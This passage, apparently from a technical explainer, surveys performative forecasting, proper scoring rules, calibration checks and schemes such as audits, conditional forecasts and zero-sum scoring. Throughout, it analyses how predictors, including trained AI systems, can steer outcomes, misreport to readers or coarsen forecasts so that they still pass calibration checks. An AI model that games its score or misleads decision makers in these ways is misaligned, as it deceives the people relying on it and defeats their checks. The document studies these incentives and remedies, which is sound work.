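Here c is the precision of public information and n is the precision he buys. m is the average strength of the policy response, and H is the weight the policy-maker gives her own information. On average, a fraction 1 − mH of the pressure reaches the outcome.

In Nieto-Barthaburu's example, c and m are 1, H is 1/2, and each unit of precision costs 0.5. Without intervention, precision at first reduces the forecaster's loss at a rate of 1 per unit. He buys 0.41 units, the point at which that rate has fallen to 0.5. With intervention, only half of the pressure reaches the outcome. Because the loss is the squared error, precision is worth a quarter as much, or 0.25 per unit at first, which is less than it costs, so he buys none.

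The forecaster's incentive to buy information falls further as the policy-maker responds more strongly or becomes better informed, until she offsets the pressure completely on average. If she overreacts beyond that point, his incentive rises again. Uncertainty about how strongly she will respond makes his forecasts worse but doesn't change how much information he buys, because researching economic pressures doesn't help him predict the strength of her response.

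If the policy-maker publishes her information, he has less to learn. But he can predict her response and allow for it, so he again benefits from knowing about the full pressure. Which effect is larger depends on the parameters. If m were 1.5 in the example and precision cost 0.1 per unit, he would buy none if she kept her information secret and 1.16 units if she published it.

Nieto-Barthaburu cites a 2010 study by Patton and Timmermann in which professional forecasters made nearly the same short-range predictions of US inflation and growth, which suggests that they relied on the same public data. This similarity fits the model, but it could also happen because the public data are good.

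People can stay careful when they expect to be corrected. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied professional tennis officials before and after 2006, when tournaments began letting players challenge calls and have the Hawk-Eye camera system review them. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the officials' initial calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often under review, a difference that could be due to chance.

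The officials did change which errors they made. They wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often on balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often on balls that landed up to 20 mm in. Overturning an "out" call is more awkward, because the call has already stopped play and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the shift is less certain when Almog and colleagues compare only events observed both with and without review. The officials also had a reason for care that the models of effort omit. A large stadium screen shows each reversal, so the crowd can judge the original call even after the system corrects it.

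## What changes when the forecast affects the outcome?

The policy-maker in Nieto-Barthaburu's model offsets economic pressures without looking at the forecast. When people act on the forecast itself, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry this week. A higher number sends more drivers to the pumps, so if the newspaper publishes q, the probability of a shortage becomes

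f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q

The probability is 20% if the newspaper publishes 0% and 70% if it publishes 100%, so the forecast is performative. Only the fixed-point forecast, 40%, is still accurate after drivers react, because publishing it makes the probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Honesty needs a new definition here, because the predictor's belief about the shortage depends on the forecast it publishes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability the predictor assigns to the outcome after making that forecast.

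People can react even to poor forecasts. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI system repeatedly predicted whether participants would take one box or two in a game. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% during the task, even though its prediction policy was fixed. The gain came from participants for whom it always predicted two boxes, and who increasingly took two.

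### When no forecast is accurate

Some forecasts change the outcome in a way that makes them wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Boeken and colleagues show the problem with a simple version of the earlier Covid-19 example. The government imposes distancing rules whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. There will be few cases with the rules and many without them. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no forecast is accurate.

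In 1954, Herbert Simon proved, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper, that an accurate forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For a single probability, a graph of f(q), the probability of the outcome when the forecast is q, shows why. The curve can't start below 0% or end above 100%, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal f(q) = q somewhere, and the forecast is accurate at that point. The government's threshold creates a break at 50%, where the curve jumps over the diagonal.

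When no forecast would be accurate, the one with the best expected score may be harmful. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. The best report for them under the Brier score is 70%, the closest number to 90% that doesn't trigger the care. Its expected loss is 0.13, compared with 0.42 for a report of 71%, but the patients don't get the extra care and their risk of death stays at 90%.

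Perdomo proves that a predictor can always make itself calibrated by choosing its forecasts partly at random, even if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome's probability jump. In the Covid example, it could toss a coin to choose between forecasting 49% and 51%. Case numbers would then be high half the time, which looks right to anyone who treats the two forecasts as the same. But a calibrated predictor can still have a high loss. Suppose an event becomes exactly as likely as forecast, so that f(q) = q. A predictor that always publishes 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it has the worst expected Brier loss of any constant forecast, 0.25. Always publishing 0% or always publishing 100% would reduce the loss to zero.

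### How a proper score fails

In the petrol example, the expected Brier loss from publishing q is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.2 + 0.1q

The accurate forecast of 40% has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0% has the lowest expected loss, 0.20. A predictor that minimizes expected loss therefore publishes 0%, even though its own estimate of the chance of a shortage after that forecast is 20%.

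The formula from the first section splits the loss into uncertainty, f(1 − f), and inaccuracy, (q − f)². With a forecast of 40%, the uncertainty is 0.24 and the inaccuracy is zero. With a forecast of 0%, the uncertainty is 0.16 and the inaccuracy is 0.04. The predictor accepts the inaccuracy of the 0% forecast because that forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. A strictly proper score guarantees honesty only when the predictor cannot affect the uncertainty.

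A forecast also gives the predictor a stake in the outcome. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 40% incurs a loss of 0.36 if there is a shortage and 0.16 if there isn't, so the predictor has an incentive to favor no shortage. Only a forecast of 50% gives the same loss either way. Lowering the forecast from 40% to 39% reduces the uncertainty term by about 0.001 and adds only 0.000025 of inaccuracy.

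Changing the score does not solve the problem. Under the log score, the best petrol forecast is 17.6%, but the probability of a shortage is then 28.8%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score and every fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a situation in which that fixed point is the only accurate forecast but another forecast has a better expected score. They also show that if the response f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point.

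### A correction between the report and its readers

Now suppose the newspaper's software moves every raw report halfway toward 40% before publication, so

q = 0.5r + 0.2

The predictor's Brier score still uses r. The probability of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.5(0.5r + 0.2), or 0.3 + 0.25r. A report of 40% is still accurate, but the expected loss is now 0.3 − 0.35r + 0.5r², so the report that minimizes it moves from 0% to 35%.

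The correction helps because it weakens the report's influence. Each point in the raw report used to change the probability of a shortage by half a point, and now changes it by a quarter of a point. Let β be this influence and p* the accurate report. If β is below ½, the best report is

p* + β(p* − ½)/(1 − 2β)

or the nearest permitted number if this falls outside the range from 0% to 100%. When β is small, the distortion is almost proportional to it. The predictor exaggerates away from 50%, so its forecasts are too low when p* is below 50% and too high when p* is above it. When β reaches ½, as in the original example, nothing holds the predictor back and it goes to the limit.

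A badly chosen correction changes which raw report is accurate. If the software moves every raw report r halfway toward 80%, readers see q = 0.5r + 0.4, and the probability of a shortage becomes 0.4 + 0.25r. The accurate raw report is 53.3%, but readers see 66.7%.

| Correction | Accurate raw report | What readers then see | Best raw report | Chance of a shortage after the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
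| None | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Halfway toward 40% | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38.8% |
| Halfway toward 80% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 55% | 53.8% |
| Always publish 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The first correction leaves the accurate report at 40% only because it pulls reports toward exactly 40%, and an editor who already knew that number would not need a predictor. The third correction has the most extreme form of this problem, because it removes the incentive to distort by ignoring the report.

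Other corrections strengthen the incentive. Platt scaling with a factor of √3 multiplies the influence of a report near 50% by √3, but it reduces the influence of reports near 0% and 100% by squeezing them together.

These results also depend on scoring the raw report. If the score uses the published number, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1q again, so the predictor minimizes its loss by making q as low as possible. With the first correction, it reports 0% and readers see 20%, the lowest number the software can produce. The probability of a shortage is then 30%.

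### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues derive a limit on the inaccuracy of the best report. With two possible outcomes, a best report strictly between 0% and 100% differs from the event's probability by

influence × (stake in the event ÷ rate at which the stake changes with the report)

The stake is the difference between the predictor's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the stake is 2r − 1 and changes at a rate of 2, so the gap is β(r − ½). The gap is therefore at most half the influence, β, or 25 percentage points in the original petrol example. Under the log score, it is at most about 0.22 times the influence, or 11 points, which is almost exactly the gap between 17.6% and 28.8%. Dividing these figures by 1 − β gives the maximum distance from the fixed point, provided β is below 1.

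With two outcomes, a suitable score can make the gap as small as desired if the designer knows an upper limit on the influence. The score that Oesterheld and colleagues use grows exponentially. One version pays

e^(Kr) · (1/K + 1 − r) if the event happens

e^(Kr) · (1/K − r) if it does not

The stake is then e^(Kr), and its rate of change is K times the stake itself, so the gap between the forecast and the probability is the influence divided by K. With K = 50, the best petrol forecast is 42%, and the probability of a shortage is then 41%.

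To guarantee this accuracy, the score must penalize errors extremely unevenly. With K = 50, a small error lowers the predictor's score about 4,200 times as much when the probability is 67% as when it is 50%. A person would hardly care about accuracy at 50%, and an AI system trained on this score might learn very little there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has the same defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The guarantee also fails if someone later adds a correction that raises the forecast's influence on the outcome above the limit the score was designed for.

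With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes cannot guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Suppose a forecast gives probabilities for three election candidates, and the designer knows only a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence voters. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can then guarantee errors below a certain size. When the influence is weak, this unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of the influence.

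Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score and random linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of the runs had distances between 0.042 and 0.138. However, few single forecasts affect the world as strongly as these simulated ones did. The regression line the researchers fitted implies an average influence of about 0.56, slightly more than in the petrol example.

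The problem arises because the predictor takes its own influence into account. If it instead treated the latest probability of a shortage as given and published that number next time, its forecasts would start at 0%, move to 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and approach 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods reach fixed points in this way under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets do too when each trader has little weight. In Hudson's hospital, where there is no fixed point, such a predictor's forecasts would keep crossing the 70% threshold.

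### When several forecasts are accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of its forecast, and the probability of a run becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Of these, 10% and 90% have the lowest expected Brier loss, 0.09 each. But the system's best report overall is 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054. The score therefore rewards the system for causing a bank run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

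Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects even to a predictor that always reports a fixed point, because it can still choose which one comes true. He proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice. The predictor must report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted the set, or any part of it, and acted on that. When the rule is restricted to ranges and readers' reactions meet a mild condition, the reported range runs from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach. For the bank, a 30% chance of a run without a forecast would give a range of 10% to 30%, and a 70% chance would give 70% to 90%.

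Heitzig's rule specifies what the predictor should report but gives it no incentive to do so, and he notes that sets are difficult to elicit with proper scores. A downstream correction adds another difficulty, because if software replaces the range with its midpoint, the predictor has to recompute the set from how people react to midpoints.

### Audits

Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a predictor that faces random audits. In one version, the event has a probability p before the forecast, and the forecast r moves it part of the way toward r:

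f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p

The petrol example is the case with p = 0.4 and α = 0.5. The expected audit penalty is k(r − p)², like the cost of misreporting in the earlier example of the department and the finance office. If k is large enough, the best report under the Brier score is

p + α(p − ½)/(k + 1 − 2α)

For the petrol forecast, this is 30% with k = 0.5, 35% with k = 1 and 39% with k = 5. It approaches 40% as k increases but never reaches it. Chan proves that, unless p is exactly 50%, no finite penalty of this kind makes honesty optimal under any strictly proper score. This is because a tiny distortion adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, while the gain from shifting the event is proportional to the distortion.

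In Chan's other version, confident forecasts make the event less certain. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay home if a forecaster says their candidate is sure to win. If the forecaster reports a probability r, the true probability moves toward 50% by a fraction 4(r − ½)² of the distance. If the candidate's chance would be 80% without a forecast, the accurate forecast is 73%. The best report under the Brier score is 68%, which makes the chance 76%. The predictor now hedges instead of exaggerating, so a user who doesn't know how people will react can't tell which way to correct the report.

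Chan proposes paying a fixed fee and relying only on the audit. The predictor then does best to report p, and later changes to its report don't affect its pay, so the incentive remains the same under any correction. But Chan defines an honest report as the probability before publication. In the election example, an honest report of 80% would reduce the candidate's chance to 69%, so readers who took the 80% literally would be wrong. The auditor also needs evidence of what the predictor believed, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

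### Forecasts for each possible action

A predictor can avoid influencing its own answer by forecasting what will happen under each action people might take. In the Covid example, it could say there will be few cases with distancing rules and many without them. Both statements are true whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues call a target "forecast-invariant" if the forecast doesn't influence it in this way. They prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast influences the outcome entirely through the action.

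This remedy also works well under correction. Software that changes the numbers may change what the government does, but the probability of many cases under each policy stays the same. A bad correction therefore can't move the accurate forecast as it did in the petrol example. But the list of actions must be detailed enough. A forecast for "order from supplier A" is still performative if it affects how early the manager orders and early orders are more likely to arrive on time. Hudson shows that even a long list of actions can be searched with few comparisons.

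Accurate answers exist in this case, but ordinary scores may not elicit them. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed this out in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapt their example. In a version with suppliers, A is late 50% of the time and B 75% of the time, and the purchasing manager chooses whichever has the lower forecast. If the predictor is honest, she chooses A, and its expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it says that A is late 80% of the time, she chooses B, and the expected loss falls to 0.19 because B is easier to predict. She never discovers the lie because she doesn't order from A. Applying the same increasing correction to both forecasts doesn't prevent this, because B's forecast stays lower.

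The predictor may even lie about the action that the manager takes. Suppose supplier A is late 10% of the time and supplier B 50%, but the manager usually uses B and will switch only if the forecast for A is below 8%. If the predictor is honest, she chooses B, and its expected loss is 0.25. If it forecasts 7% for A, she chooses A, and its expected loss is only 0.091, even though the false forecast is scored against the actual outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary score of any practical interest prevents this unless the user restricts how forecasts lead to actions. This holds whether the link from forecasts to actions is random or fixed.

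Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, restore the incentive for honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen. In the first supplier example, the manager could choose the better-looking supplier with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. She then divides the predictor's loss by the probability of the choice she made. Less likely choices get proportionally more weight, so each supplier's forecast counts fully on average. An honest predictor expects a loss of 0.25 + 0.1875, or 0.4375, whichever supplier looks better. Saying 80% for A raises that expected loss by 0.09.

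The predictor doesn't need to know how the manager decides, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen, so this method works whatever correction comes between the report and the choice. The manager must still record the probability of her choice after the correction, and score the raw forecasts. She also has to choose the worse supplier one time in ten, which raises her average rate of late deliveries from 50% to 52.5%. As with underusing data, she must commit in advance to doing this after she sees the forecasts. She should not make this commitment if one of the options could be catastrophic.

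A manager who can put a value on every result could instead pay the predictor in proportion to her own gain. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a proper score to this payment so that the predictor also reports the true probability for the action she takes. The score must be small enough that the predictor never earns more by steering her to an action whose result is easier to predict, so she needs to know how much better the best action is than the alternatives. This arrangement may fail if software corrects the forecasts. If the correction would make the worse supplier look better, the predictor has to distort its forecasts to lead her to the right one.

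### Scoring only the inaccuracy

The predictor manipulates outcomes to reduce the uncertainty term in its loss. Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes that term and penalizes only the squared gap between the forecast and the probability that results from it. In the petrol example, this penalty is (q − 0.2 − 0.5q)², which is zero at 40% and positive for every other forecast.

The user doesn't know the resulting probability, but can estimate the penalty from repeated outcomes. Suppose a forecast q applies to n similar cases, and the event happens in a fraction h of them. The estimated penalty is

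(h − q)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the gap due to chance. With n = 2 and a forecast of 40%, the penalty is 0.36 if both events happen, 0.16 if neither does, and −0.24 if only one does. If the true probability is 40%, the average penalty is exactly zero. Any single estimate may be far off, but a predictor that minimizes its average penalty still does best by being accurate.

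The method needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and the same action. It could work for a newspaper that publishes one number for many similar towns, but not for a presidential election. The forecast need not be conditional, but an accurate forecast must exist. If there are several accurate forecasts, the predictor is indifferent among them, so it no longer has a reason to cause a bank run but might still cause one. Likewise, the predictor no longer gains by lying about supplier A, but it also loses nothing by doing so if the manager orders only from B.

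With a correction in place, the method ensures the accuracy of whichever number it scores. If the software moves petrol forecasts halfway toward 80% and the penalty applies to the raw report, the predictor reports 53.3%, which is accurate, but readers see 66.7%. If the penalty applies to the published number, the predictor reports 0%, which the software turns into an accurate 40%. The user has to decide which number needs to be accurate.

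### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and needs only one outcome to score them. Each predictor forecasts the result of every action, and its score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A choice that makes the outcome easier to predict raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so none gains by steering the manager toward that choice.

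Suppose both predictors falsely forecast that supplier A will be late 80% of the time, so the manager plans to order from B. Under Hudson's rule, she judges each supplier by the more favourable of its two forecasts. One predictor can then make her switch to A by reporting the true rate, 50%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so it gains 0.09 by deviating, which makes the false consensus unstable. If both predictors had instead made B look too good, either could report the truth about B without changing her choice and would again beat the other.

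Hudson proves that the manager chooses the best action in every equilibrium, and that among scores that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum score can achieve this. The proof assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities. If one predictor has information that the others lack, they can't expose its lies as easily. Honesty about the actions the manager doesn't take is only weakly optimal, though a rival can exploit a large enough lie.

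In a toy experiment, Hudson trained neural networks to predict eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately let the networks learn from the effect of their forecasts on a simulated decision maker. With an ordinary score, accuracy rose for the chosen actions but fell sharply across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results improved. The zero-sum score also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned, and when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it worked faster than removing the effect of forecasts on decisions from the training.

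A correction affects the choice of action more than the predictors' honesty. If the score uses raw reports and every rival is honest, a predictor can't expect a score above zero whatever the manager does, so honesty remains an equilibrium under any correction. An increasing correction that treats all forecasts alike leaves the ranking of the two suppliers unchanged. But if the software makes A look worse than B, the manager will choose B, and the predictors have no reason to prevent it.

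Averaging the forecasts before the manager sees them is safe with two predictors if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, Hudson finds that the predictors can all understate the best action in equilibrium, because no single predictor can move the average far enough to change her choice.

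## Can calibration checks catch a predictor that distorts?

Few users can make rival predictors compete or observe several outcomes of the same forecast. More often, they check calibration by comparing each reported number with how often the event then happened. This exposes a predictor that adds 10 points to every forecast, but not one that gives the same number to cases it knows have different probabilities.

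Suppose the firm that sells backup orders also forecasts late deliveries. The true chance of a late delivery is 70% on half of all days and 10% on the other half, and the firm knows which days are which. A late delivery costs the purchasing manager $4,000 and a backup costs $2,000, so she orders a backup whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. The firm reports 50% on all the 70% days and on a random half of the 10% days, and reports 10% on the rest. Two-thirds of the days with a 50% forecast have a 70% chance of a late delivery and one-third have a 10% chance, so deliveries are late on exactly half of them.

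| Forecasts | Days with a backup order | Manager's average daily cost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (70% or 10%) | 50% | $1,200 | 0.15 |
| Coarsened (50% or 10%) | 75% | $1,600 | 0.21 |
| Always 40% | 0% | $1,600 | 0.24 |

The coarsened forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so recalibration leaves them unchanged. Yet the manager pays as much as she would if she knew only the overall frequency of 40%. The firm can't get her to order on more than 75% of days, because giving the 50% forecast to more of the 10% days would make that forecast too high.

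### How far a calibrated predictor can distort

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies a predictor that knows the true probabilities and has a stake in what the reader does. The reader trusts each forecast as long as the record so far is calibrated within a margin that shrinks over time. Otherwise the reader ignores the forecast, which leaves the predictor worse off.

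Their main result covers stationary, ergodic processes, whose statistical pattern stays the same over time and whose long-run averages are the same in every run. For these processes, a calibrated predictor's long-run forecasts must be a coarsening of the truthful ones, meaning that the predictor mixes cases with different probabilities and reports the average probability of each mixture. Conversely, the predictor can produce any coarsening that uses finitely many distinct forecasts and almost never fail the calibration test.

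In one example, each day's weather matches the previous day's 80% of the time, so the true chance of rain is 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. A forecaster can report 60% and 40% instead and still be calibrated, as long as the days she labels 60% include two 80% days for every 20% day. She can't report 100% and 0%, because it would rain on only 80% of the days she labels 100%. A calibration check would therefore catch overconfident forecasts, but it can miss forecasts that are vaguer than they could be.

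Individual forecasts can still be far from the predictor's belief. Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform that knows the market has either a 5% or a 95% chance of being favourable. The platform wants a reputation for precision, but vaguer forecasts keep users on the site for longer. With suitable numbers, its best policy among those that are calibrated is to report 15% and 85%, which requires reporting 85% on one in nine of the days when it believes the chance is 5%.

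If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the predictor's best long-run payoff equals what it could get by publicly committing to a coarsening rule in advance, a situation economists call Bayesian persuasion. The test replaces the commitment because the predictor must keep its mixtures in the right proportions to keep being believed.

A forecaster can pass the test without knowledge, because Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that partly random forecasts can stay calibrated whatever happens. But knowledge makes strategic forecasting more profitable. If the firm didn't know which days were risky, it could stay calibrated by always reporting 40%, but the manager would never order a backup.

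A reader might instead judge forecasts by regret, meaning how much better off she would have been taking the same action every time. Jain and Perchet prove that a reader who follows calibrated forecasts has no long-run regret, even counting only the days with the same forecast. On the 50% days, for example, the manager pays $2,000 on average whether she orders or waits, so her regret is zero and she has no reason to suspect the firm.

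Readers who learn which action has worked best after each forecast can be easier to exploit than readers who test calibration. In Jain and Perchet's example, a predictor uses one forecast for days when the true probability is 20% and another for days when it is 80%, then swaps them halfway through. The reader responds to the whole record, so he adapts slowly and then settles on actions that suit neither kind of day. The predictor averages about 2.55 per round, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test, which would have exposed the swap.

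### Using the margin for error

Any practical check has to tolerate some error, because even honest forecasts match outcomes only approximately. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a self-interested predictor would use this tolerance. They assume that the predictor's payoff depends only on how the reader responds to the forecast, and that the check averages the absolute gap between reported and actual frequencies. The predictor then does best by reporting numbers that are too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom and exact in the middle, although either of the distorted ranges may be empty.

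In the supplier example, an average tolerance of 2 percentage points lets the firm report 50% on 80% of days, up from 75%. Deliveries are late on 47.5% of those days. The manager's average cost rises to $1,680, so she would do better ignoring the forecasts. Feng and Tang note that neural networks often show the same pattern of errors at both ends of the scale, so ordinary training can also produce the pattern, and finding it doesn't establish a motive.

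A predictor can also learn to do this from past cases. Tang and Fang (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, give an algorithm that learns a persuasive predictor subject to a form of calibration tied to readers' decisions. With one reader, the learned predictor does as well as a sender that knows the underlying probabilities.

### When honest reports look miscalibrated

A calibration measure summarizes a calibration check in one number, such as the average gap between reported probabilities and actual frequencies. A predictor rewarded on that number may have an incentive to misreport, even if its reward doesn't depend on what the reader does.

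Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider a predictor whose beliefs are all different and spread between 1/3 and 2/3. If it reports them honestly, each forecast appears only once and differs from its outcome, 0 or 1, by at least 1/3. If it always reports 50%, the gap between that forecast and the event's overall frequency is close to zero. Grouping similar forecasts into bins helps, but Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never worsens the score on any of the earlier measures they examine. These measures therefore favour reporting a single number for every case.

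In a sequence of forecasts, a predictor can also use later forecasts to offset earlier calibration errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three-day blocks. In each block, a fair coin decides whether the event happens on the first day. The event never happens on the second day and always happens on the third. An honest predictor reports 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the event may have happened on 54 of the first days, which makes the 50% forecasts look 4 points too low.

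A strategic predictor also reports 50% on the first day. If the event happens that day, the predictor reports 50% again on the second day, when it knows the event is impossible. If the event doesn't happen, the predictor reports 50% on the third day, when it knows the event is certain. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts come true, so its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is twice as bad (0.167 instead of 0.083).

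Some measures, such as U-calibration, aim to protect readers directly. U-calibration is the largest regret any reader could have from following the forecasts instead of taking the same action every day. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that it rewards hedging. Suppose the true chance is 20% on 500 days and 80% on the next 500. By luck, the event happens on 110 of the first 500 days, or 22%. A reader who acts only on forecasts above 21% would have done better by acting every day, so U-calibration penalizes the honest predictor.

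If the predictor reports 40% and 60% instead, the event would have to happen on more than 200 of the first 500 days to cause such regret, which is practically impossible. Over T forecasts, the honest predictor's expected penalty grows in proportion to √T, while the hedging predictor's shrinks exponentially toward zero.

The hedged forecasts are worse for many readers. Someone who should act only when the chance is above 30% will act needlessly on the first 500 days if she follows them. The measure doesn't count her loss because acting every day, the better of her two fixed choices, would have had the same result. The honest predictor's penalty per forecast becomes small in a long record, but a user who picks the predictor with the lowest penalty will still pick the one that hedges.

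### Repairing the measures

Haghtalab and colleagues propose calculating the error on random samples that include each day with 50% probability. In the three-day blocks, a sample may then include a coin flip but omit the forecast meant to offset it, so the strategic predictor also incurs errors by chance. Under this measure, an honest predictor's expected penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible one. Honesty is therefore nearly optimal, though misreporting may still bring a small gain.

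Sampling doesn't stop the predictor from hedging with 40% and 60%, because the event is just as unlikely to happen too often in a random half of the days. Qiao and Zhao therefore use a different measure. For each possible threshold, they add up outcome minus forecast over all forecasts at or below that threshold. The penalty is the largest of these totals, ignoring sign. The hedging predictor's 40% forecasts imply 200 events in the first 500 days, but only about 100 happen, so its penalty is about 100, compared with around 10 for an honest predictor.

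When this measure is combined with sampling and the events are independent with fixed probabilities, an honest predictor's penalty is within a constant factor of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. If later probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, a similar guarantee requires some random noise in the probabilities. Qiao and Zhao prove that without this noise, no measure can give calibrated forecasts a low penalty, limit every reader's regret and also keep honesty close to optimal.

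A calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the predictor makes all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts at a threshold between 0 and 1, add up the errors on each side, square the two totals and average the result over all possible thresholds. Chance adds the same expected amount whatever the predictor reports, so honest reports have the lowest expected error.

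However, this measure detects coarsening poorly. For a calibrated predictor and randomly drawn cases, its expected value is the Brier score divided by the number of forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts in the supplier example, the expected value is 0.00015 for honest reports and 0.00021 for coarsened ones. That difference is smaller than the chance variation in a single record.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no calibration measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive between forecasts. Suppose a predictor gives a 50% chance of heads for each of 20 fair coin flips, and all of them come up tails, which happens about once in a million times. If the next 20 events are certain to happen, the predictor can dishonestly forecast 50% for those too. Half of the 40 events it gave a 50% chance will then have happened,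 so its record will look perfect. To reduce this incentive, the researchers ignore errors small enough to be due to chance and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The possible gain from dishonesty then shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

These repairs help with a predictor whose only goal is a good calibration score. But the firm selling backup orders would still coarsen its forecasts, because it would gain more from the extra sales than from a slightly better score.

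### Judging forecasts only after extreme events

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how this rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, using the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

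They simulated a quantity that forecasters can only partly predict, and compared errors over all cases with errors over the highest 5% of outcomes.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerated forecast is by far the worst overall, but has the lowest error when outcomes are extreme. Looking only at extreme outcomes can also lead to a bad correction. A statistician who looked only at the highest 5% of outcomes would find the best possible forecasts about 1.4 too low on average. Adding 1.4 to every forecast would raise the overall error from 0.67 to about 2.6.

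Giving extreme events extra weight creates a milder version of the problem. If a reviewer counts the Brier loss nine times when a disaster happens and once when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% minimizes its expected loss by reporting 50%. Lerch and colleagues point out that the effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. If good forecasters can predict most disasters, honest forecasts do well even when reviewers look only at disasters.

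The error comes from grouping forecasts by outcome. Tichy (2023) gives a supermarket example in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. If an item sells nothing on a given day, its forecast was too high, since nobody forecasts negative sales. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead, as a calibration check does. Such a check would expose the exaggerated forecast in the simulation, because it is 2.5 too high in every group.

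The choice of evaluation method affects current comparisons of weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do best when the evaluation counted only records that occurred. The AI models generally did better on scores that emphasize extremes but also penalize false alarms. The AI models forecast too few records, while the physics-based model produced more false alarms. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, so it is weak evidence of which model better distinguishes days with records from other days.

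One of these alternative scores counts only the part of the squared error that concerns values beyond the record. No report has a better expected score than an honest forecast of the average, but Biegert and colleagues note that the score penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which may favour cautious models.

### Checks that detect coarsening

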